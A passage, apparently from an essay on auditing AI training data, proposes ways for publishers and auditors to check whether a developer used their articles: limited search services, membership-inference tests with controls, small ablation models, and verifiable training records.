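The service would need limits to protect private text. If people could search for any phrase, they could recover a document one word at a time by trying possible next words and keeping those with a count above zero. Accepting only whole articles and restricting the number of queries would make this much harder. The service should also keep a record of duplicates the developer removed. If the corpus contains a reprint from the manufacturer's site, that record could show that the *Herald* had carried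 the same text.

Developers could also calculate token probabilities for articles that auditors submit. The auditor would mix suspect articles with controls, in random order, so that the developer could not tell which results mattered. The developer would run the same articles through a version of the model from before a particular stage of training, which would serve as the reference model. Banaei and colleagues needed 87 pairs of documents to detect a collection this way, which is practical for a site with thousands of articles. The test would cover only text added to training after the earlier version.

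To find out whether a site changes a model's answers, a developer could train two small models on its own data, one with the site and one without. This would be much cheaper than retraining the commercial model, although a small model may respond differently than the commercial one. For answers based on retrieval, the developer would only need to provide a log of the pages the chatbot fetched.

All these arrangements rely on the developer to use the real training data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to check this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer gives a verifier the data, the training code and several saved versions of the model. The verifier then repeats short stretches of training to see whether each version leads to the next. The data could be kept from the public, but at least one outside body would have to see it.
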